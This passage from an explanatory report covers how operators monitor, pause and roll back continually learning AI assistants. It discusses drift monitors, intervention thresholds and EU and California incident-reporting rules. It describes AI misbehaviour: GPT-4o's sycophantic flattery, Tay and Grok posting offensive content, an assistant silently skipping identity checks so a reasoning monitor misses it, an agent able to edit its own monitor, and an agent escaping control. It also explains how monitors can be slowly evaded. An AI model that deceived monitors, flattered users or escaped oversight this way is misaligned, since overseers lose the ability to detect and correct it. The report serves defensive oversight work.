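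This many false alarms would overwhelm a person, but a program can respond to them automatically with little harm. If the assistant answers flagged requests without its memory, a false alarm only gives the customer a less personal reply. The monitor seems most useful as an automatic precaution like this. It cannot detect violations caused by changed weights or a new tool. The researchers also did not test it on agents such as OpenClaw, which read their memory files directly, without a separate retrieval step where a monitor could intervene.

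### Estimating risk over a system's lifetime

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but the company also needs to know which part of the system to correct. Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose CENTRY, a model that would monitor a system for as long as it runs and estimate how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and its underlying model. It uses only the system's inputs and outputs. CENTRY predicts the next exchange, measures how surprising the real one is, infers the likely cause and updates itself. The surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability that CENTRY had assigned to what happened.

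In an invented example, an assistant that answers doctors' questions about medicines normally gives cautious answers. CENTRY puts the chance of a confident answer without a source at 4%. When the assistant gives such an answer, the surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the limit of 2.5. CENTRY then rates the risk from the data at 0.98, from the hardware at 0.01 and from the model at 0.04. Only the data rating is above its limit, so CENTRY switches off an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

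This would be very useful if it worked, but Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested it in experiments. Bad data and a bad model can produce the same behaviour, and then no one can tell them apart by watching from outside. To learn the difference, CENTRY needs records of past behaviour with well-supported causes, and a new kind of system will have few of them. The model also does not include memory stores and tools as separate components, although much of the drift in today's assistants occurs there.

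The paper proves a limit on the average detection delay, but the proof assumes that the monitor knows the new rate of drift from the moment it begins. A real monitor would have to discover that rate. The paper also acknowledges that surprise is different from harm. The system may give an unusual answer that is excellent, or a harmful one that is typical of it.

### Why monitors age

People usually tune a monitor to the version of a system they released. As the system learns, the monitor may raise alarms about things the system now handles well and miss new kinds of failure. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Suppose such a monitor looks for signs that the electricity company's assistant is skipping an identity check. In March the assistant writes that it has not verified the customer but will continue anyway. By June it has a note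 that returning customers need no check, so it skips the check for them without mentioning it, and the monitor does not flag it.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to return a set of possible answers and should leave out the right one no more than 10% of the time. When the researchers replaced the model with a smaller one but kept the old settings, the system left out the right answer 16.4% of the time. When they set the system up again with fresh data, the rate was 9.9%. The study measured missed answers rather than alarms, and the researchers replaced the whole model at once, but an alarm threshold tuned to an earlier version can fail for the same reason.

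A monitor that keeps learning as the system changes can avoid this problem, but it can miss gradual change. Suppose it treats the previous month as normal and sounds an alarm if refunds' share of actions rises by more than three percentage points. If that share starts at 5% and grows by one point a month, it will reach 17% after a year without setting off the alarm. CENTRY could have the same weakness, because it keeps updating its baseline for expected behaviour.

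Marín and Chaudhary would let automatic adjustments make a monitor stricter but never more lenient, because otherwise an attacker could slowly train it to accept bad behaviour. But monitors can also gradually become too cautious. They describe a loop in which a system has little data about some group of people, so it blocks more of their requests, counts those blocks as further evidence of trouble and becomes stricter still. The company therefore needs a person who can loosen a threshold after looking at the evidence.

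The operator can compare the assistant's current behavior with last month's and with the original baseline, and can test the monitor itself. If staff plant 50 known violations every month and the monitor catches 47 in March but only 38 in June, it needs retuning. Some of the planted violations should be of new kinds, because a monitor can keep catching old kinds while missing recent ones. Filters for things that learning hardly affects, such as abusive language, should need less attention.

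### Who can see what

The company that uses an assistant rarely has all the information it needs to monitor it:

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model | Weights, updates, and requests and answers from many customers, within the limits of contracts and privacy law | What happened after an answer, and any memory or tools that a customer runs itself |
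| Deployer | Its own assistant's answers, notes and actions, and its customers' complaints | Weights, training data and problems at other companies |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer or deployer opens to them, often for a few weeks | Changes after the audit ends |
| Authority | Documents, incident reports and anything it has the legal power to demand | Everyday behaviour that nobody reports |

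The developer is best placed to notice patterns across customers. If an update makes assistants slightly too generous with refunds, each company may see two or three odd cases, while the developer could see thousands. But the deployer knows the context of each case, so only the electricity company can tell whether a £300 refund was an error or a settlement that its lawyers had agreed. The developer and deployer therefore need a way to exchange reports quickly, and the deployer needs notice of every update so that it can run its fixed questions again.

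Good access does not guarantee good monitoring, and in 2026 an outside review found gaps in a leading laboratory's monitoring. An auditor can look for such gaps by planting violations and checking whether anyone responds. After the visit, the auditor could keep checking by leaving a fixed test in place and receiving the results every month. An authority depends even more than an auditor on information from others. The legal duties to monitor high-risk systems help only if the provider collects the right data, and inspecting individual copies more closely raises privacy objections.

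Systems on users' own machines are the hardest to monitor. An agent such as OpenClaw can reach the user's files, passwords and other programs. If it uses a model over the internet, the model's developer sees the text the agent sends, but not everything that happens on the computer afterwards. If the model also runs on the user's computer, the developer may see nothing.

When an agent runs on a user's own computer, the monitoring has to be installed with it. A small program could check for leaked passwords and, if the user agrees, send the developer only weekly totals, such as three leaks blocked, which would reveal much less than a copy of the user's files. But an agent that can edit any file on the computer can also edit the monitor, so the monitor should run under a separate account that the agent cannot change.

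## Deciding when to intervene and how to undo a change

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. Corrective action is any step that stops or reverses harmful behaviour, such as pausing a system's learning, cutting its access to tools, restoring an earlier version or withdrawing the product. Once a system has begun to do harm, the operator needs to stop it within hours or days. Companies and governments also have to decide how widely a system may spread before they restrict it, often before anyone has seen clear harm. A company may depend on its assistant so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off, even if doing so would take only ten minutes.

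### From the first extra violation to the repair

The response to harmful behaviour has four stages:

1. Detection lasts until the monitor raises an alarm.
2. Decision lasts until someone with authority has checked the alarm and chosen a response.
3. Execution lasts until the response has taken effect and the harmful behaviour has stopped.
4. Recovery lasts until the operator has repaired the damage, as far as possible.

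Suppose an assistant handles one million interactions a day, and a change doubles its violation rate from 0.5% to 1%. That adds 5,000 violations a day. If reviewers read 1,000 answers a day, the alarm goes off after 3.3 days on average, as it did for the electricity company, because the delay depends on sample size, not traffic. The operator then takes half a day to decide and one day to restore an earlier version. Over the full 4.8 days, the change causes 24,000 extra violations.

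If the assistant's weights also change every five hours, as those of Cursor's coding agent can, about 16 more updates will follow the harmful one before the alarm sounds. Another seven will follow before the operator restores the earlier version, unless someone pauses learning first.

The operator can save time at each stage. It could let the person on duty apply a stopgap, such as blocking all refunds, without waiting for a meeting or a full restoration. It could also read more answers:

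| | Detection | Decision | Execution | Extra violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3.3 days | 12 hours | 24 hours | 24,000 |
| Stopgap by the person on duty | 3.3 days | 1 hour | 1 hour | 17,000 |
| Ten times as many answers read | 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12,500 |
| Both | 1 day | 1 hour | 1 hour | 5,400 |

The table assumes that the stopgap prevents every violation. In practice it may prevent only some, but it takes little effort to prepare and needs no extra reviewers.

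Recovery can take much longer than the other stages. Under the original plan, the assistant gives 4.8 million answers before the operator restores the old version, and about 48,000 of them are violations, including those that would have happened anyway. Staff have to find the violations before they can correct them. If each correction takes five minutes, correcting them all takes 4,000 hours, or 500 working days for one person. Some harm can't be undone, such as the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

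### How sure to be before pausing

Pausing a system has a cost, so an operator can't do it at every odd result. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a pause would avoid if it is, and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or

p > C / H

If a pause costs £10,000 and would avoid £200,000 of harm, the operator should pause the system once the probability of that harm exceeds 5%. Other units work too, as long as both amounts are in the same unit.

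If a harm would be 20 times as bad as a pause, an operator who pauses the system at exactly a 5% chance of harm breaks even, because 20 such pauses prevent one harm on average. The other 19 turn out to have been unnecessary, which may look like incompetence. But an operator who waits until harm is more likely than not will wait far too long.

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold for intervening. If the assistant sends out wrong bills, the company can correct them later, so waiting a day for better evidence does little damage. But no later correction helps if the assistant reveals where someone is hiding from a violent partner. With a harm of 200 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

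False alarms raise the threshold for pausing because they increase the loss from each pause. Customers may leave if they find the service closed for the third time in a month. If the loss from a pause doubles from 1 to 2, the threshold for a harm of 20 rises from 5% to 10%. It also rises to 10% if the loss stays at 1 but a pause would prevent only half the harm, for instance because the assistant has already sent the emails.

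The operator still has to estimate p. An alarm that goes off by mistake every 183 days gives about two false alarms a year. If the system deteriorates once every two years, one alarm in five is genuine, and the operator should pause at every alarm. If it deteriorates once in 20 years, about 2% of alarms are genuine, and the operator should look at the evidence first. The operator of a new product has no record of how often it deteriorates and has to guess.

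It is better to set the threshold for intervening before an alarm, because people who would lose money from a pause have a reason to argue that the danger is small. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, moves towards this by requiring signatories to report why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

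### Tay, GPT-4o and Grok

Three public incidents give an idea of how long companies take to intervene and undo a change. Most of the details come from the companies' own accounts: Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and a statement by xAI (2025). Times for Grok are in Pacific time.

| | Tay, 2016 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Grok, 2025 |
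|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A chatbot learned from Twitter users | OpenAI released a newly trained version | xAI's software added outdated instructions |
| Start | 23 March | 24 April | 7 July, about 11 p.m. |
| Company saw the problem | By 25 March | By 27 April | Morning of 8 July |
| First corrective action | Taken offline by 25 March | New instructions late on 27 April | Disabled on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July |
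| Previous version restored | No | About 29 April | Faulty instructions deleted after an investigation |
| Learning in use | Yes | No | No |

Tay was a Twitter chatbot that imitated how a 19-year-old woman talks. According to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls*, it used people's replies to refine how it talked, and it was soon posting offensive messages. Microsoft apologised and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again on 30 March while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs. Tay is too old to indicate how a modern model would behave, but it is a rare case of a public chatbot that learned from strangers. It is unclear how much of the harm came from learning, since a chatbot can also repeat what somebody has just typed without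 storing it.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained, tested and approved the update before releasing it, so this was not continual learning. But the training used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A system that learned directly from ratings could become sycophantic in the same way without anyone approving a release.

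Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead and later called this the wrong decision. Faster monitoring would not have helped at that point, because the company already had the testers' warning and gave it too little weight.

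OpenAI took about three days after the release to conclude that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's general instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

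Grok's case was faster. The bot answers people who mention it on the social network X, and on 8 July it began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". If xAI's staff noticed at 8 a.m. (the company gives no exact time), detection took nine hours and the next two stages took about seven. xAI says it disabled the bot because abuse of it was increasing. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the public explanation came late on Friday, three days later. An operator can therefore stop a system before being able to explain publicly what went wrong.

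xAI says that the underlying model had not changed. Its software had added old instructions to the bot's prompt, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. In a thread that already contained hate speech, the bot then produced more of it. This is adaptation within a conversation, and xAI describes nothing that carried over from one thread to the next.

How long the incident lasted depends on which change was responsible. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that xAI had published another new instruction on 6 July, for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed it on the night of 8 July. If that instruction contributed, the problem began about a day earlier than in xAI's account.

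Responses probably take longer in most cases than they did in these three, where thousands of people could see the behaviour and complain about it. A slight tendency to give unjustified refunds would cause fewer complaints and could last for months.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores an earlier checkpoint, memory store or configuration. Rolling back GPT-4o was fairly simple because OpenAI knew which version had come before the faulty one and had replaced that earlier version only days before. A system that keeps learning may have no obvious version to return to.

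If 16 updates have followed the harmful one, the operator can find it in four tests by testing the version in the middle, discarding the half of the range that cannot contain the start of the problem, and repeating. Distinguishing a violation rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes roughly 5,000 judged answers per version. Four tests therefore need about 20,000 answers, or more than 330 hours of reading at a minute each, unless an AI model does most of it. The method also assumes that a single update caused the fault and that the fault then stayed. If the system drifted a little with every update, each version is slightly worse than the one before and there is no last good version. The operator then has to choose how much useful learning to give up for more safety.

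**Contaminated memory.** Restoring a model's earlier weights leaves its saved memories unchanged, so the restored model can read a bad note from before the rollback and behave as it did then. OpenAI found that users' saved memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they did so in general. Similarly, in Tallam's experiment, most of a change in behaviour persisted after the original instructions were restored.

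The operator can look for the bad note by leaving out one item at a time. xAI did this with Grok's instructions and identified three lines as the cause. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, gives a general formula for the value of a single item i in the information c that a model receives:

ΔUᵢ = E[U | c] − E[U | c without i]

U measures how well the task went, and E is its average. Suppose an assistant handles 90% of refund requests properly with all its notes and 97% without note 17. The value of note 17 is then −7 percentage points, and the operator should probably delete it. The test can miss notes that do harm only in combination, and notes with the same content, because removing one of these changes nothing while the other remains. Qiu suggests averaging a note's value over many orders in which the notes could be added, but this takes far more tests. The formula is meant to measure how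 useful information is, and Qiu's paper reports no experiment on finding harmful memories.

Undoing a change can also erase useful things the system has learned. Suppose the assistant wrote 400 notes after the fault began and three of them are bad. Restoring the memory store from before the fault deletes all 400. If the notes are stored as text, staff can copy the 397 good ones back. If the learning is stored in the model's weights, the operator would have to restore the old checkpoint and train it again on selected data. That is possible only if the company kept the data, and customers may have good reasons to want it deleted.

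Many effects of a change lie outside the system. After xAI had acted against Grok, it was still removing the bot's posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Nobody can remove the copies that readers saved. A developer that has published a model's weights can't make people delete them. Other AI systems may also have trained on the faulty system's outputs. By the time OpenAI removed the "goblin" reward that had formed a habit in one model, the reward had already affected the next one, and a developer has even less control over models that other companies train.

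A rollback can also destroy evidence. If the operator overwrites the faulty memory store, nobody can find out which note caused the harm or which customers it affected. The operator should save the whole faulty state before restoring an old one, and keep it where no working system can load it. Tay's second appearance and Grok's use of outdated instructions both happened because a company accidentally reactivated something it had stopped using.

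### Choosing how to stop the system

An operator often has a milder choice than shutting everything down:

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing learning | Further changes | Everything the system has already learned to do |
| Cutting access | Actions through a particular tool or connection | Harmful answers, and actions through other tools |
| Automatic circuit breaker | Learning or access, depending on its design, without waiting for a person | Harm that its monitor does not detect |
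| Expiring authorisation | Use after a set date, unless someone renews it | Harm before that date |
| Withdrawal | Use of every copy the provider controls | Downloaded copies and effects that have already spread |

Each of these actions has its own threshold. Suppose pausing learning does 0.1 units of harm, because customers hardly notice, and would prevent 4 units. The operator should then pause learning once the probability of the larger harm reaches 2.5%. If withdrawing the product does 10 units of harm and would prevent 20, the threshold is 50%. A sensible operator therefore pauses learning on weak evidence, cuts access as the evidence grows and withdraws the system only when the evidence is strong. Pausing learning does more harm in systems that have to adapt quickly, such as fraud detectors.

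Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor finds that a system is becoming unpredictable or moving towards behaviour that no test has covered. In the example with one million interactions, this would remove the half-day spent on a decision and prevent 2,500 violations, but detection would still take 3.3 days. A breaker that only pauses learning can be very sensitive, because a false alarm does little damage. One that shuts down the whole service needs stronger evidence, and attackers might learn to trigger it.

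Automatic rollback also leaves the cause of a bad change in place. If an assistant learned to give unjustified refunds because customers gave it high ratings for them, the restored version will get the same ratings and may learn the same habit again. The breaker could then trip every week. It makes more sense to let software stop the learning and require a person to fix the cause before learning restarts.

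Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose "gated adaptation", which stops a system from gathering experience beyond the range where evaluators' forecasts are reliable. For example, if forecasts are reliable for only 2,000 messages, the system would stop learning after 2,000 until someone tests it again. This doesn't depend on an alarm, so it also limits faults that the monitor cannot detect. The researchers have not yet tested either mechanism.

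Permission to use an AI system could also expire unless it is renewed, even if nobody has noticed a problem. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each use of a system, such as one clinical task in one hospital. The certificate would record the evidence behind the approval, an expiry date, and any conditions, such as a human veto. An authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or evidence of drift, and insurers and customers could check its status.

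The proposal has not been tried, and the right certificate period would be hard to choose. With 90-day certificates, a hidden fault that begins at a random time continues for 45 days on average before the next assessment, which may still miss it. With 30-day certificates, the average falls to 15 days, but three times as many assessments are needed. Someone must also be able to enforce the expiry. If a hospital has no other way to sort its emergency patients, the authority will probably extend the certificate.

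Withdrawing a model requires a list of every running copy. Even OpenAI, which controlled the computers involved in the Hugging Face break-in, found one more checkpoint in use six days after it had reportedly shut down that family of models. A developer whose customers run the model themselves would find it much harder to list every copy.

### How far to let a system spread

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why societies find it hard to restrict a technology at the right time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". This problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma.

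Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict problems such as air pollution. By the time the problems were obvious, so many other things depended on cars that they were hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change also becomes harder politically, because groups that benefit from a technology form around it and resist restrictions.

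The electricity company could get into the same position. In the first month, its assistant answers 1,000 enquiries a day. If each takes a person five minutes, about ten employees could take over. Two years later the assistant answers 100,000 a day, and the company would need more than 1,000 people to replace it. By then the company knows far more about the assistant's faults, but it has dismissed most of the staff who used to do the work.

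Continual learning makes both sides of the dilemma worse. Early experience with a system is a poorer guide to later harm, because the system will have changed by then. Customers would also lose more in a rollback with each month of use, so the system becomes harder to replace even if the number of customers stays the same.

Collingridge thought that predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and reverse it at little cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of his other suggestions, including keeping different options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Collingridge also preferred many small units to a few very large ones. The electricity company could follow this advice by using assistants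 from two suppliers and keeping some trained staff. A drawback of small units is that separate instances of a learning system are harder to test.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how likely and serious the mistakes will be. If prediction were hopeless, there would be no reason to prefer the correctable option to any other. Speed can also matter more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy concludes that people usually know some things about a new technology but not everything, and that at least some of the options they develop should be easy to correct.

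This objection is convincing, as the threshold rule shows. Suppose keeping 100 trained employees in reserve costs £4 million a year, and the company sees a 10% chance each year of having to withdraw its assistant. The reserve is worthwhile if it would save more than £40 million in a withdrawal. This calculation requires a prediction, although a rough one may be enough. For learning systems, the experiments on drift already justify some spending of this kind, even though they don't give a reliable rate.

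Gradual release is the most practical way to learn about a system while it is still easy to change. As an example of a suitable safeguard, the European Commission's code lists limiting access to vetted users and widening it as monitoring results come in. But a small trial can miss rare harm for months. For a system that learns, the length of each stage also matters, because a two-week trial can't show what the system will have learned after six months, however many people take part.

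### Reporting deadlines and powers to withdraw

A good operator should act much sooner than the legal deadlines for reporting an incident. Under the European Commission's code, a developer has 15 days to report that its model appears to have contributed to serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or to a breach of fundamental rights. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

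California's SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In 15 days, the assistant with one million interactions a day would produce 75,000 extra violations and, if updated every five hours, change 72 times. The 15-day period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has longer to report it. Reports filed by these deadlines can inform authorities, but the operator has to stop the harm long before they are due.

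Reports are more useful for deciding how widely a type of system should spread, because an authority can compare reports from several companies. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Companies may hesitate to report, although the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether this will always hold in practice.

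The code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also calls for developers to keep records in advance, because information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices the incident. These records are especially important for an assistant that condenses its own notes, because the original entries may be gone within days.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), these reports should allow authorities to take corrective measures in time. The duty has little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

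The EU and California differ more in their powers to stop a model than in their deadlines. The EU code requires developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks are unacceptable, or if developers can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. A developer might therefore have to act on a forecast of drift before any harm occurs. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including through recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SB 53's reporting rules let California's authorities review reports and pass them on, but don't let them order a developer to switch off a model.

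The definitions also leave gaps. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in California if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone would not meet that part of the definition, though it might meet another part.

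The EU code covers models rather than complete AI systems, although developers should consider the software around a model when they assess its risks. If a note in a customer's memory store causes an assistant to misbehave, recalling the model may not solve the problem, because the customer could connect a different model to the same store and it would read the same note.
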